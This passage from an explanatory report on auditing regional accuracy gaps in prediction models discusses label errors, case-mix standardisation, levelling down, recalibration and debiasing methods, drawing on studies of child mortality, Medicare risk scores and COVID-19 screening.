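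The error does more harm if the developers trained the model on the same register, because the model learns that families who don't register deaths are at low risk. Test data from that register contain the same error, so the audit cannot reveal it. The auditor needs a second source, such as interviews with a sample of families. In earlier work, the Mayo researchers found that diagnosis codes identified 31% of children with asthma, while software that read the clinical notes identified 81%.

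The Dollar Street photographs have a similar problem because their labels follow a fixed list of objects, so a straw mat may be labelled "bed" and a clay pot "refrigerator". Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, relabelled the collection and found that the label did not match the object in 38.25% of cases on average. They then searched for images by function, for example "object that provides a place to sleep", instead of by name. This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes in the share of correct images found. The median reduction was 6 points for the 2021 model CLIP and 11 points for the 2025 model SigLIP 2.

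Part of the measured gap therefore comes from the labels. But searching by function also found fewer correct images overall. Searching by both name and function worked better, markedly improving results for poorer homes and only slightly lowering them for richer ones. Nwatu and colleagues relied largely on AI models to find the mismatches, with some corrections by hand. If those models misname objects in poor homes more often, the 38.25% figure is too high.

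An auditor can re-check the labels of a random sample of cases, including those the model seems to have got right. Re-checking only the apparent errors can raise the model's measured accuracy but never lower it. The people who re-check the labels should not see the model's predictions.

### An outcome that is harder to predict

If two children have identical records and only one of them dies, no model that uses those records can tell them apart, and such pairs may be more common in some regions than in others. Linsenmeier and Shrader gave a similar explanation for most of the variation in weather forecast accuracy, as did Fahim and colleagues for the low AUROC in Dhaka. The limit these pairs place on accuracy also depends on the model's inputs, so adding one survey question might raise it.

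To estimate the highest accuracy the inputs allow in a region, an auditor can train a model only on that region's data, with the same inputs, and compare it with the national model on the same test cases. If the local model does no better, the inputs may be what limits accuracy. But a local model can also do poorly because it had too few cases to learn from, so the auditor should check that its learning curve has levelled off.

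A region can also look harder to predict because of its case mix, as when a narrow spread of risks lowers the AUROC. In the Dollar Street dataset, for example, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) counts 2,141 low-income photographs from Africa and none from Europe. If a model recognised 60% of objects in low-income homes, 75% in middle-income homes and 85% in high-income homes in every region, it would still score 80% in Europe and 67% in Africa, given the actual numbers of photographs.

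With one characteristic, such as income, the auditor can simply compare homes at the same level. With many, they can standardise the case mix as follows:

1. Train a second model to guess from the inputs whether a case comes from the rich or the poor region. If it can't beat chance, the two regions have a similar mix, and no adjustment is needed.
2. Give each test case in the rich region a weight equal to its odds of coming from the poor region. If the second model puts the probability at 80%, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If it says 10%, the weight is 0.11.
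3. Recompute the rich region's accuracy with these weights. The result estimates how well the model does there on cases like those in the poor region.

The estimate is unreliable if only a few cases in the rich region resemble those in the poor one, because those few cases then receive most of the weight.

### Inputs that mean something different

If a tin roof indicates poverty on the Coast but not in the Hills, a model trained on Coast data will make wrong predictions about Hills families, no matter how many Coast examples it has.

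In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) tested how well models that predict death in hospital work outside the place where they were trained. They used records of 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The models had 14 inputs, such as age, temperature and blood pressure. They trained each model at one of the ten largest hospitals and tested it at another, then did the same with four regions of the country.

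| Result after the move (median) | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in AUROC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Calibration slope | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Gap between racial groups in the share of deaths missed | 9 points | 4 points |

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Moving a model between regions hardly changed its AUROC or calibration. The regional models may have done better because they were trained on data from several hospitals, but they also had about three times as much data, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

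The gap between racial groups shrank but did not disappear. Singh and colleagues compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with all other patients. They conclude that the usual accuracy checks can miss disparities between groups. This is sound advice, but the evidence for the disparities is weaker than it looks. The medians ignore which group the gap favoured, and this varied, so noise alone would give a figure above zero. For instance, when a model moved from the Midwest to the West, the gap was 6.4 points, with an interval from −7.7 to 17.4. Using a single cut-off could also create a gap if the groups had different death rates. The study also did not compare rich and poor patients.

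The distribution of inputs differed significantly between every pair of hospitals. Race was directly linked to nine inputs, four of which also varied by hospital. Singh and colleagues infer that the relationship between inputs and deaths in one hospital will not hold in another, but they did not measure this directly. Larger differences in inputs were only weakly related to larger losses of accuracy.

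A more direct test is to train one model on cases from the rich region and another on the same number from the poor region, then test both in the poor region. Equal numbers rule out the amount of data as an explanation. The auditor should also weight the rich region's training cases so that they resemble the poor region's. If the model trained on the weighted cases still does worse, the relationship between inputs and outcomes probably differs between the two regions.

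### Applying the tests to one gap

In the example at the start, a ministry's poverty model sorted 94% of Coast households correctly and 60% of Hills households. Suppose the ministry surveys another 4,000 Hills households for training and keeps its 500 test households there separate. The auditor could then work through the gap of 34 points:

1. **Re-check the labels.** Surveyors revisit 100 Hills households that the model seemed to get wrong and 100 that it seemed to get right. The label was wrong for 30 of the first group and 5 of the second. The corrected accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 69%. The ministry then has all 500 test households re-checked. A similar check on the Coast finds almost no errors.
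2. **Standardise the case mix.** The Hills have many households close to the poverty line, which are hard to classify anywhere. When the auditor weights the Coast households to resemble those in the Hills, accuracy on the Coast falls to 84%.
3. **Blank out answers.** Hills families left more survey questions unanswered. With the same pattern of blanks, accuracy on the Coast falls to 80%.
4. **Draw a learning curve.** With 250 extra Hills households in the training data, accuracy in the Hills rises from 69% to 73%. It reaches 77% with 1,000 and 78% with 2,000, and stays there with 4,000.

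| After this step | Coast | Hills | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| Labels re-checked | 94% | 69% | 25 points |
| Case mix standardised | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| Answers blanked out | 80% | 69% | 11 points |
| Hills households added to training | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

The first 9 points that the auditor removed from the accuracy gap came from errors in the test labels. The next 14 come from the data. Fuller answers might recover 4 of them, and the other 10 would need questions that better separate households near the poverty line. Only the last 9 came from a fault in the model, which retraining fixes. The remaining 2 points are within the margin of error for 500 households.

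A model trained only on the 4,000 Hills households also reaches 78%, which supports the view that this is the highest accuracy these inputs allow. If a model trained on 4,000 Coast households, weighted to resemble those in the Hills, reached only 70% in the Hills, the Hills would need their own training data because the signs of poverty differ.

If accuracy in the Hills instead stayed at 69% however many local households the ministry added, and the local model did no better, collecting more data of the same kind would waste money. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor should try a more flexible type of model, since a simple one may be unable to use the extra data. The auditor should also check the training labels, because mistakes in them can keep accuracy from rising.

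The number of points assigned to each cause depends on the order of the steps. Households near the poverty line may also be the ones that leave questions blank, and in that case the first step will include the effect of both causes. An auditor can repeat the analysis in a different order and report the range.

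## When a regional gap is unfair

After retraining, the ministry's poverty model sorts 78% of Hills households correctly, compared with 94% on the Coast. Even when the causes of that gap are known, whether it is unfair depends on the test used, and the same predictions can pass some tests and fail others. Some researchers would treat any gap as a defect, while others would accept this one because Hills households are harder to sort with the survey's questions. Officials might care more about how many poor Hills families go without aid, or whether the model beats the local official who used to choose recipients.

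### Equal accuracy everywhere

The simplest standard is that a fair model works equally well in every region. Anyone with test data can check this, and it protects small, poor regions from a developer who cares only about the national average. But whether a model meets the standard depends on the measure, since a model that predicts risks correctly everywhere can have equal AUROCs and very unequal Brier scores across regions.

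A more serious problem is that a developer can close a gap by making the better-served region worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. Suppose 100 children die in each of two regions, and health workers visit every child the model flags:

| Model | Coast deaths flagged | Hills deaths flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
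| Original | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Lower cut-off in the Hills | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Higher cut-off on the Coast as well | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Lowering the cut-off in the Hills finds ten more children there but also causes more false alarms. If the Hills staff can't handle any more, raising the cut-off on the Coast instead misses ten more children and helps nobody in the Hills. Yet of these options, only raising the Coast cut-off gives the two regions equal sensitivity.

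The case would be different if the Coast's spare health workers moved to the Hills and found more children there. The ministry would then be shifting help from one region to another, which it might well defend. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that don't help the worse-served group.

Developers can level down without meaning to, because of how fairness software chooses a model:

1. The rule requires only that the groups match. Finding 10% of deaths in both regions satisfies it as well as finding 90% in both.
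2. Among the models that match, the software looks for the most accurate one.
3. Changing a prediction costs the least accuracy where the model was least sure of it.
4. Both regions have such uncertain cases. The cheapest solution is therefore to raise some predictions in the Hills and lower some on the Coast.

Raising the Hills fully to the Coast's level would mean overriding predictions the model makes with fairly high confidence, which lowers accuracy more.

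Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard example data. Both toolkits raised the figure for the worse-off group and lowered it for the better-off one. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer-vision study in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases, on average, in every group. Developers can easily overlook this because fairness reports usually give only the gap. An audit should also publish the figure for each region.

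Their alternative is a floor that any region may exceed, such as finding at least 70% of deaths in every region. A floor gives the developer no reason to harm the Coast. But somebody has to choose the number, and where the inputs are poor, the model may reach it only by flagging nearly every child.

### When the outcome is harder to predict

Fahim and colleagues reject equal accuracy as a general standard. Their model of child deaths in Bangladesh had its lowest AUROC in Dhaka, the richest division. They agree that performance should be equalized when a gap comes from biased inputs or a biased stand-in for the outcome. But their model does not use race or ethnicity, and it predicts death, which they say the survey records in the same way for rich and poor. They argue that where the inputs explain less of the outcome, a uniform AUROC is "neither expected nor a meaningful goal".

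The analysis by Pfohl and colleagues supports this view, but only where the data represent the population well, and survey data may not. If some kinds of people are missing, comparing accuracy between groups can mislead. So can the main alternative, which tests whether the outcome still depends on the group among people who are otherwise alike. Both methods then require explicit assumptions about why those people are missing. If surveyors skipped the remotest Hills villages, for example, a model could pass both tests and still fail there.

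The weakness of the argument is that developers can use it to excuse almost any gap. A developer whose model fails in a poor region can always say that outcomes there are harder to predict, but the developer also chose the inputs. In the Bangladesh data, 71% of the deaths occurred in the first 28 days of life. Clinical notes from the delivery might predict some of these deaths better than a household survey does, although the study could not test that. Deaths may also be recorded less evenly than Fahim and colleagues suggest, because the data rely on mothers' memories of their births, and a mother may leave out a baby who lived only a few hours.

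Whether a gap is unfair also depends on whom it harms. In Bangladesh, the richest division has the low AUROC, so accepting it does little harm to the poor. Linsenmeier and Shrader attribute about two-thirds of the worldwide variation in weather forecast accuracy to geography, but much of the resulting inaccuracy falls on poor tropical countries. Geography also doesn't excuse the part of the gap that comes from missing weather stations.

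A developer who relies on this argument should have to show, at a minimum, that a model trained on local data does no better and that they have tried any affordable extra inputs.

### Who gets help and who is missed

Another approach judges the decisions people make with a model. A model can be accurate everywhere and still direct help to the wrong people, because accuracy measures only agreement with the target the developers chose.

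Suppose each chronic illness leads to $1,000 of medical spending a year in a city, but only $600 in a remote district where the nearest hospital is a day away. A model predicts spending perfectly in both places, and a care programme accepts anyone with predicted spending of $3,000 or more. City patients qualify with three illnesses but remote patients need five, even though an accuracy audit would find no errors in either place.

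Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The tool scored patients by predicted medical costs and did not use race. The researchers compared the scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its extra-care programme.

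| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual annual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual annual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The tool would have passed an audit of its cost predictions, since patients with the same score cost roughly the same whatever their race. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they faced more barriers to care and trusted the health system less. In a simulation, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

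Changing what the model predicted removed part of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model. But the programme was meant to help sick people, so that loss matters less.

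An auditor may not need much data to compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to test a method for choosing among such targets.

Judging decisions requires a separate measure of need, and records of illness are least reliable in regions with few clinics. A count of chronic conditions misses those that no doctor has diagnosed. An inaccurate model can also pass an audit that checks only each region's share of aid. If a ministry gave every region the right number of places but filled them by lottery, most poor families would still miss out.

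### The Medicare risk score

Deaths are a more even measure of health than diagnoses because US records include them whether or not the person had seen a doctor. *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score* (Parikh, Linn and colleagues, 2025) uses deaths to check a risk score in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. The score predicts a person's spending in the next year from their age, sex and 86 groups of recorded diagnoses. Medicare uses it to adjust payments to private insurers and spending targets for groups of doctors and hospitals.

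The team used 2018 records of 4.17 million people, about 875,000 of them rural, to predict spending and deaths in 2019. For deaths, they fitted a separate model with the same inputs as the score. The table shows the results for rural patients, split by whether they also had Medicaid.

| Rural patients | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending, Medicare only | $8,112 | $7,924 |
| Annual spending, Medicare and Medicaid | $12,810 | $11,599 |
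| Deaths within a year, Medicare only | 3.41% | 3.69% |
| Deaths within a year, Medicare and Medicaid | 5.53% | 6.73% |

The score predicted urban spending well, and the mortality model slightly overpredicted urban deaths. But rural patients died more often than urban patients with similar records. Parikh and colleagues report 1.17 rural deaths for every death predicted, while the averages in the table imply about 1.12, so the direction of the error is clearer than its size. An audit of spending alone would miss this error and suggest that the score, if anything, favors rural patients.

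Other evidence shows the same mismatch between spending and health. Rural Health Research Gateway's *Are HCC Risk Scores a Reliable Health Status Indicator* (2025) reports that rural residents have more chronic conditions and higher mortality than urban residents, but consistently lower risk scores. *Rethinking rurality* compared the most rural quarter of US hospital regions with the most urban quarter. Mortality adjusted for age, sex and race was 4.50% in the rural quarter and 3.95% in the urban one, but price-adjusted Medicare spending per person was about $650 lower in the rural quarter.

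Parikh and colleagues think that poor access to care leaves many rural illnesses undiagnosed and untreated. The problem is more likely to be a lack of specialist and hospital care than a lack of basic appointments, since *Rethinking rurality* found that slightly more Medicare patients in the rural regions had seen a primary care doctor.

The error's effect on rural patients is less clear. Parikh and colleagues argue that payments fall short of what rural patients' true risk would justify. But the score also predicts more spending than rural patients generate, so an insurer could profit by enrolling them and restricting their care, or it could use the extra money to improve their care. The study can't show which happens, and the researchers call for more research. Mortality is also an imperfect guide to payment, because some of the extra deaths may have causes that medical spending can't change.

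### Compared with what the region would otherwise have

A model can be less accurate in a poor region than in a rich one and still improve predictions more in the poor region. Suppose a new weather model cuts the typical error from 2 degrees to 1.5 in a rich country, and from 3.5 to 2.5 in a poor one. The poor country still has the worse forecast, but its error fell twice as much, so it would lose more if the model were withheld until it was equally accurate everywhere.

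For decisions about people, researchers can make this comparison with net benefit, which combines the cases a model finds with its false alarms:

net benefit = share of people correctly flagged − share wrongly flagged × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the risk at which the programme acts. A ministry that visits every child with a risk of 5% or more is accepting up to 19 unnecessary visits for each child who would otherwise die, so an unnecessary visit counts as 1/19 of a death found. The figures below are for the Bangladesh model's 2022 test data, per 1,000 children:

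| Strategy | Deaths found | Unnecessary visits | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit everybody | 31 | 969 | −20 |
| Visit the tenth with the highest predicted risk | 13 | 87 | 9 |

Fahim and colleagues report 8.3 for the model at a cut-off of 5%, which selects roughly a tenth of the children. An auditor could repeat the calculation for each region, but the best alternative to the model depends on the region's death rate. If more than 5% of a region's children die, visiting every child is better at this cut-off than visiting none, so the model has to outperform a stronger alternative.

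Requiring a model only to beat the current situation sets a low bar for neglected regions. A government that never built weather stations would get credit for a forecast that a rich country would reject. The model should therefore also have to beat the best affordable alternative. In Togo and Nigeria, for example, the satellite poverty map did better than survey averages for large areas but worse than a crude rule that copied the nearest surveyed neighbour. The alternatives should also include other uses of the money, such as hiring midwives.

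### Accurate predictions that nobody can act on

The Bangladesh results weakly suggest that a model may work best in the poorest regions. But Fahim and colleagues' advice to target home visits in the poorer divisions works only if staff there can make them.

Suppose a model flags the riskiest 100 of every 1,000 children in each of two regions:

| | Coast | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| Children who would die, per 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
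| Of those, children the model flags | 4 | 25 |
| Flagged children whom staff can visit | 100 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Children who would die and get a visit | 4 | 5 |

The model flags half of the children who would die in the Hills and 40% of those on the Coast. But if the Hills staff visit flagged children at random, they reach only 10% of the children who would die, compared with 40% on the Coast. An accuracy audit would rate the Hills as the better-served region, although vehicles and nurses would help there more than any improvement to the model.

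The timing of visits can matter as much as staffing. The Bangladesh model flagged 43% of the children who died. If 71% of the deaths among these flagged children fell in the first 28 days, a programme that first visited families a month after birth could reach in time only about 12% of all the children who died.

Local health workers know whether a clinic has fuel and how soon after a birth they can visit. Developers and outside auditors usually don't, and developers also have a stake in the audit's result. Officials are responsible for the programme, so it makes sense for them to set the standard for an unfair gap, but they may prefer not to publish a bad result. The Latin American institutions that commissioned an audit of their child-risk model never released it. One safeguard is for officials to consult the people the model will affect, then publish the standard before anyone sees the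 results.

### A protocol for deciding in advance

Jafta and colleagues set out such a procedure in 2026. It audits decisions, such as refusals of credit, rather than accuracy. It tests whether people in areas where a protected group (such as an ethnic minority) is concentrated get worse decisions than comparable people elsewhere.

1. The regulator, with experts and affected people, declares which characteristics make two people comparable.
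2. The regulator declares how much decisions may vary between areas in a fair system, before looking at the decisions.
3. The auditor maps where the protected group lives and how people's characteristics vary by location, without using the decisions.
4. The auditor measures the disparity between comparable people, along with its uncertainty.
5. The auditor simulates many sets of decisions from the declared fair system in the same population, and checks whether the real disparity is unusually large.
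6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the declarations behind it.

Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *B-Fair*, define the disparity measure for the fourth step. It pairs comparable people who live in different areas and got different decisions. The score rises when the person from the area with more of the protected group got the worse decision. Chance produces some of these pairs even in a fair system, so a fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives where. The protocol paper illustrates this with two simulated cities:

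| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| True status of the system | Fair | Unfair |
| Disparity score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Cut-off borrowed from other cities | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| City's own cut-off | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |

Both cities get the wrong verdict with the borrowed cut-off and the right one with their own. The team chose these cities to illustrate the point, but the pattern also held across about 500 simulated cities of each kind, with 800 residents each. In all of them, decisions clustered by area for legitimate reasons, unlike in the cities that supplied the borrowed cut-off.

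| | Borrowed cut-off | City's own cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fair systems wrongly flagged, when the auditor knows the true geography and characteristics | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Fair systems wrongly flagged, when the auditor has to estimate them | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair systems detected, when the auditor has to estimate them | 27.4% | 22.4% |

A real auditor would have to estimate, so the last two rows are the realistic ones. Local calibration cuts false alarms by more than half but loses about a fifth of the detections. Even the borrowed cut-off misses most unfair systems, and Jafta and colleagues warn that passing the audit is weak evidence of fairness.

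The verdict depends heavily on the regulator's second declaration, which sets how local the variation in a fair system can be. In tests where the auditor knew the true geography, the audit detected 46.6% of unfair systems when the declaration allowed only broad regional variation. Allowing finer local variation reduced this to 14.6%, because much of the unfairness then counted as fair variation. Jafta and colleagues therefore want auditors to also report the verdicts under slightly stricter and looser declarations.

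The protocol's default does not suit every programme. It removes the part of each person's characteristics that their location explains, so that living in a rich area gives nobody an advantage. This makes sense for credit. In an aid programme, however, it would treat a typical household in a poor village as comparable to a typical household in a rich town, although the village household should come first. The protocol lets the regulator reject the default, and an aid ministry should do so.

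Fixed limits on accuracy gaps have a similar weakness. Suppose a regulator required every region's AUROC to be no more than 0.05 below the national figure. Even if the Bangladesh model worked equally well in all eight divisions, at least one would break this limit by chance about two times in three, because each division has so few deaths. With 400 deaths in each division, this would almost never happen.

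## Repairing a gap and deciding where to deploy

A repair works only if it suits the cause of the gap. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a 2026 review, reaches the same conclusion about methods for reducing bias in medical models.

| Cause of the gap | What can help | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A different base rate | Regional recalibration | A separate model, which wastes the other regions' data |
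| Few training examples from the region | More local labels | Relying on recalibration, which leaves the ranking unchanged |
| Incomplete inputs | Fuller records, or an input that is available everywhere | More cases with the same blanks |
| Wrong or missing outcomes | Correcting the records | Retraining or recalibrating on the wrong records |
| An outcome that is harder to predict | New inputs | Giving the region more weight in training |
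| Inputs that mean something different | Regional terms or a separate model | Changing only the intercept |

### Regional recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities that a model gives in one region and leaves the model itself alone:

new log-odds = regional intercept + regional slope × old log-odds

The log-odds of a risk p are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. To find the intercept and slope, the developer takes cases from the region with known outcomes and fits a logistic regression with the old log-odds as its only input. The intercept moves all the risks up or down. A slope below 1 pulls them closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. Suppose the Hills need an intercept of 0.2 and a slope of 0.8:

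| Old risk | Old log-odds | New log-odds | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −3.48 | 3.0% |
| 3% | −3.48 | −2.58 | 7.0% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.56 | 17.4% |

If the programme visits every child with a risk of 5% or more, it now visits two of these children instead of one. But a positive slope keeps the children in the same order of risk, so the AUROC within the region can't change. If the fitted slope is negative, the model ranks the region's children backwards, and nobody should use it there.

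Recalibrating the model by region can raise the national AUROC because it separates regions with different death rates, but it does not improve how the model ranks children within each region.

Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, recalibrated a Malawian model in 20 Kenyan hospitals. The model predicts which children admitted with pneumonia will die. In Malawi 3.2% of them had died, compared with 8.1% of the 30,343 Kenyan children used for recalibration. The slope was already close to 1, but the intercept was 0.81, so the odds of death in Kenya were about 2.2 times what the model predicted. In 20,326 children admitted in later years, the recalibrated model had an AUROC of 0.75 and an intercept of 0.13, so the odds of death were about 14% higher than predicted. Ogero and colleagues stress that the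 model was still not perfectly calibrated, which seems harsh given that recalibration had removed most of the error.

Recalibrating on too few patients can make calibration worse. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known. One model, developed on 500 patients of whom about 10% had the outcome, predicted risks that were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Recalibration on 100 local patients raised this error to 3.5 points. With 500 local patients, calibration stayed about the same or improved slightly. In real clinical data, 500 local patients were enough to largely repair a change in the event rate. But models developed on 3,000 patients were already well calibrated, and recalibrating on even 500 local patients made most of them slightly worse. A developer should therefore recalibrate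 only where the audit has found a calibration error.

When an outcome is rare, the precision of a regional intercept depends more on the number of events than on the number of people. The 2022 Bangladesh survey recorded 29 deaths in Khulna, so an intercept estimated from them has a margin of error of about ±0.36. The recalibrated risks could be 30% too low or 40% too high. Partial pooling helps here too, by pulling a noisy regional intercept towards the national one.

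Changing only the intercept needs the least data but assumes that the slope is right. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (2017) advises that this is usually insufficient if the original model was developed on a small sample, because such a model is probably overfitted and its predicted risks too extreme. Recalibration also needs a reliable record of each case's region, the same requirement that limited the corrections to poverty maps.

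### Collecting more local labels

If a model ranks people badly in a region because its training data included too few examples from there, the ministry needs more local labels. The number depends on the model. Ogero and colleagues calculated that recalibrating the Malawian model required at least 1,619 children, about 50 of whom would have died at the Malawian death rate. Building a new model takes far more data. They cite a recommended ratio of 20 events (here, deaths) for each input, so a separate Khulna model with the Bangladesh study's 26 inputs would need about 520 deaths.

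Statisticians have more exact methods, including one that Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*. It is a quick approximation, but *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (2026) warns that such approximations work best when the sample and the number of events are not small. For a small region, the developer should check the result by simulation.

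The ministry also has to decide where to collect the labels. Households in one village resemble each other, so each extra household there adds less information. Suppose the correlation between households in the same village is 0.2 and the budget covers 1,000 interviews. The equivalent number of independent households is 1,000 ÷ [1 + (households per village − 1) × 0.2]. That is about 170 for 25 households in each of 40 villages, and about 360 for 10 in each of 100 villages. The second plan costs more in travel. Choosing villages near the main road would reduce that cost, but they would be a poor substitute if the programme is meant for remote ones.

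### Pooled data or a separate model

A developer with little local data can combine it with data from elsewhere. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this in simulations. In the main results, a quarter of the patients were local, just enough to meet the minimum recommended for a local model, and the rest came from another population. In the hardest of the main cases, the two populations differed in their inputs, event rates and the effect of one input on the outcome.

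| Method | Calibration slope for local patients (ideal 1) | Range in 95% of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Local data only | 0.73 | 0.54–0.95 |
| All data, then a local intercept | 0.75 | 0.67–0.83 |
| All data, then a local intercept and slope | 0.95 | 0.72–1.24 |
| All data, with more weight on outside patients who resemble local ones | 0.81 | 0.69–0.93 |

The local intercept and slope gave the best results on average, but they varied a lot between samples. A local intercept alone gave stable results, but they were consistently wrong. Elayan and colleagues favour weighting as the safest choice when nobody knows how the populations differ. But when one input's average was four standard deviations away from the local one, weighting gave every outside patient a weight of zero and did no better than local data alone.

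Outside data helped most when samples were small. At the minimum total sample, they raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 over a purely local model. With four times as many patients, the gain was less than 0.01. These gains come from simulations in which the local and outside populations were identical, so a ministry borrowing data from a very different region would probably gain less.

If an input means something different in one region, the developer can add a regional term to the pooled model. The Hills might have their own intercept and their own weight for a tin roof, but share the other weights with the Coast. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023) notes that researchers may have to re-estimate individual effects in this way when simple recalibration fails. Estimating regional weights requires local data, so it makes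 sense to add them only for inputs the audit has shown to differ. A separate model is the extreme case, in which every weight is regional.

### Training that favours badly served places

Developers can also change how training treats each place. The method that Xie and colleagues used for crop maps in California starts from a finished ordinary model and continues training it:

1. Divide the map into cells, using a different grid from time to time.
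2. Before each pass through the data, compute the model's F1 score in every cell. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.
3. Compare each cell with the ordinary model's average across cells.
4. Set each cell's learning rate, which controls how much its data change the model. The cell with the largest shortfall gets the full rate, and cells at or above the average get zero.

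If the average is 0.57, a cell scoring 0.60 has no influence on that pass. Cells scoring 0.55, 0.46 and 0.37 get zero, half and all of the usual rate.

This cell-by-cell method made accuracy more even across the grids without lowering overall accuracy. It cut the summed deviation from 1.38 to 1.09, while the more common approach of adding a penalty for unevenness to the training objective cut it only to 1.32. The method had to start from a finished model. When Xie and colleagues applied it from the beginning of training, one version of the F1 score gave the most even results of any variant, but the overall score fell from 0.38 to 0.32. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have chosen this model, despite the levelling down.

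The method needs labels in every cell. It succeeded in California, but it was trained and tested there on random locations in the same area, so that result is little evidence of how it would perform in places without labels. In a survey with 20 households per district, some districts would score badly by chance, and training would then concentrate on noise. It would also concentrate on any region with wrong labels. The method can't help much where the inputs contain too little information, because giving a region more weight doesn't add information.

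### British and Vietnamese hospitals

Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, tested methods for reducing bias in a model that screens hospital patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They trained it on 42,385 admissions, 2.6% of them from the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and the rest from four British hospital groups. About 75% of the Vietnamese patients had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% at the British sites.

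The team tried two ways of reducing the gap between hospitals. One was to drop respiratory rate and temperature, the two inputs that differed most between the countries. The other was to change the training, using either adversarial debiasing or reinforcement learning. In adversarial debiasing, a second network is trained to identify a patient's hospital from what the first network computes, and the first network learns to predict COVID-19 while making that difficult. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for correct predictions, and the developers set the rewards to discourage differences between hospitals.

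| Model | AUROC, all hospitals | AUROC, Vietnam | Spread of false alarm rates between hospitals | Uninfected patients wrongly flagged, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.264 | 84% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.866 | 0.723 | 0.246 | 83% |
| Network without the two inputs | 0.837 | 0.677 | 0.186 | 78% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.852 | 0.757 | 0.227 | 77% |
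| Reinforcement learning | 0.858 | 0.781 | 0.204 | 76% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that debiasing makes results fairer with a modest loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning improved the neural network in Vietnam, but XGBoost without debiasing ranked Vietnamese patients better than either debiased network. The spread also narrowed partly because results in Britain got worse. Across all hospitals, where nearly all the patients were British, reinforcement learning raised the share of uninfected patients wrongly flagged from 24% to 28%.

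The remaining problem in Vietnam seems to come from the cut-off. XGBoost flagged almost everybody there, although its AUROC was only slightly below its range at the British sites (0.859 to 0.909). The team had chosen one cut-off for all hospitals using data that were 99% British. They suggest setting it separately for each hospital, which would take less effort than debiasing. The Vietnamese test set had only about 92 uninfected patients, so the difference between 76% and 84% is seven or eight people.

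Later in 2024, *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, by Yang, Dung and colleagues, tested how well a neural network trained in Oxford, without any Vietnamese patients, worked in Vietnam. The study used fewer blood tests, so its figures are lower throughout. The network scored an AUROC of 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 at a second hospital in Hanoi, which is close to guessing. The team then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a few hundred local patients, and also trained new models on those patients alone.

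| Neural network | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Trained only on the hospital's own patients | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| British model, fine-tuned on the hospital's own patients | 0.707 | 0.650 |

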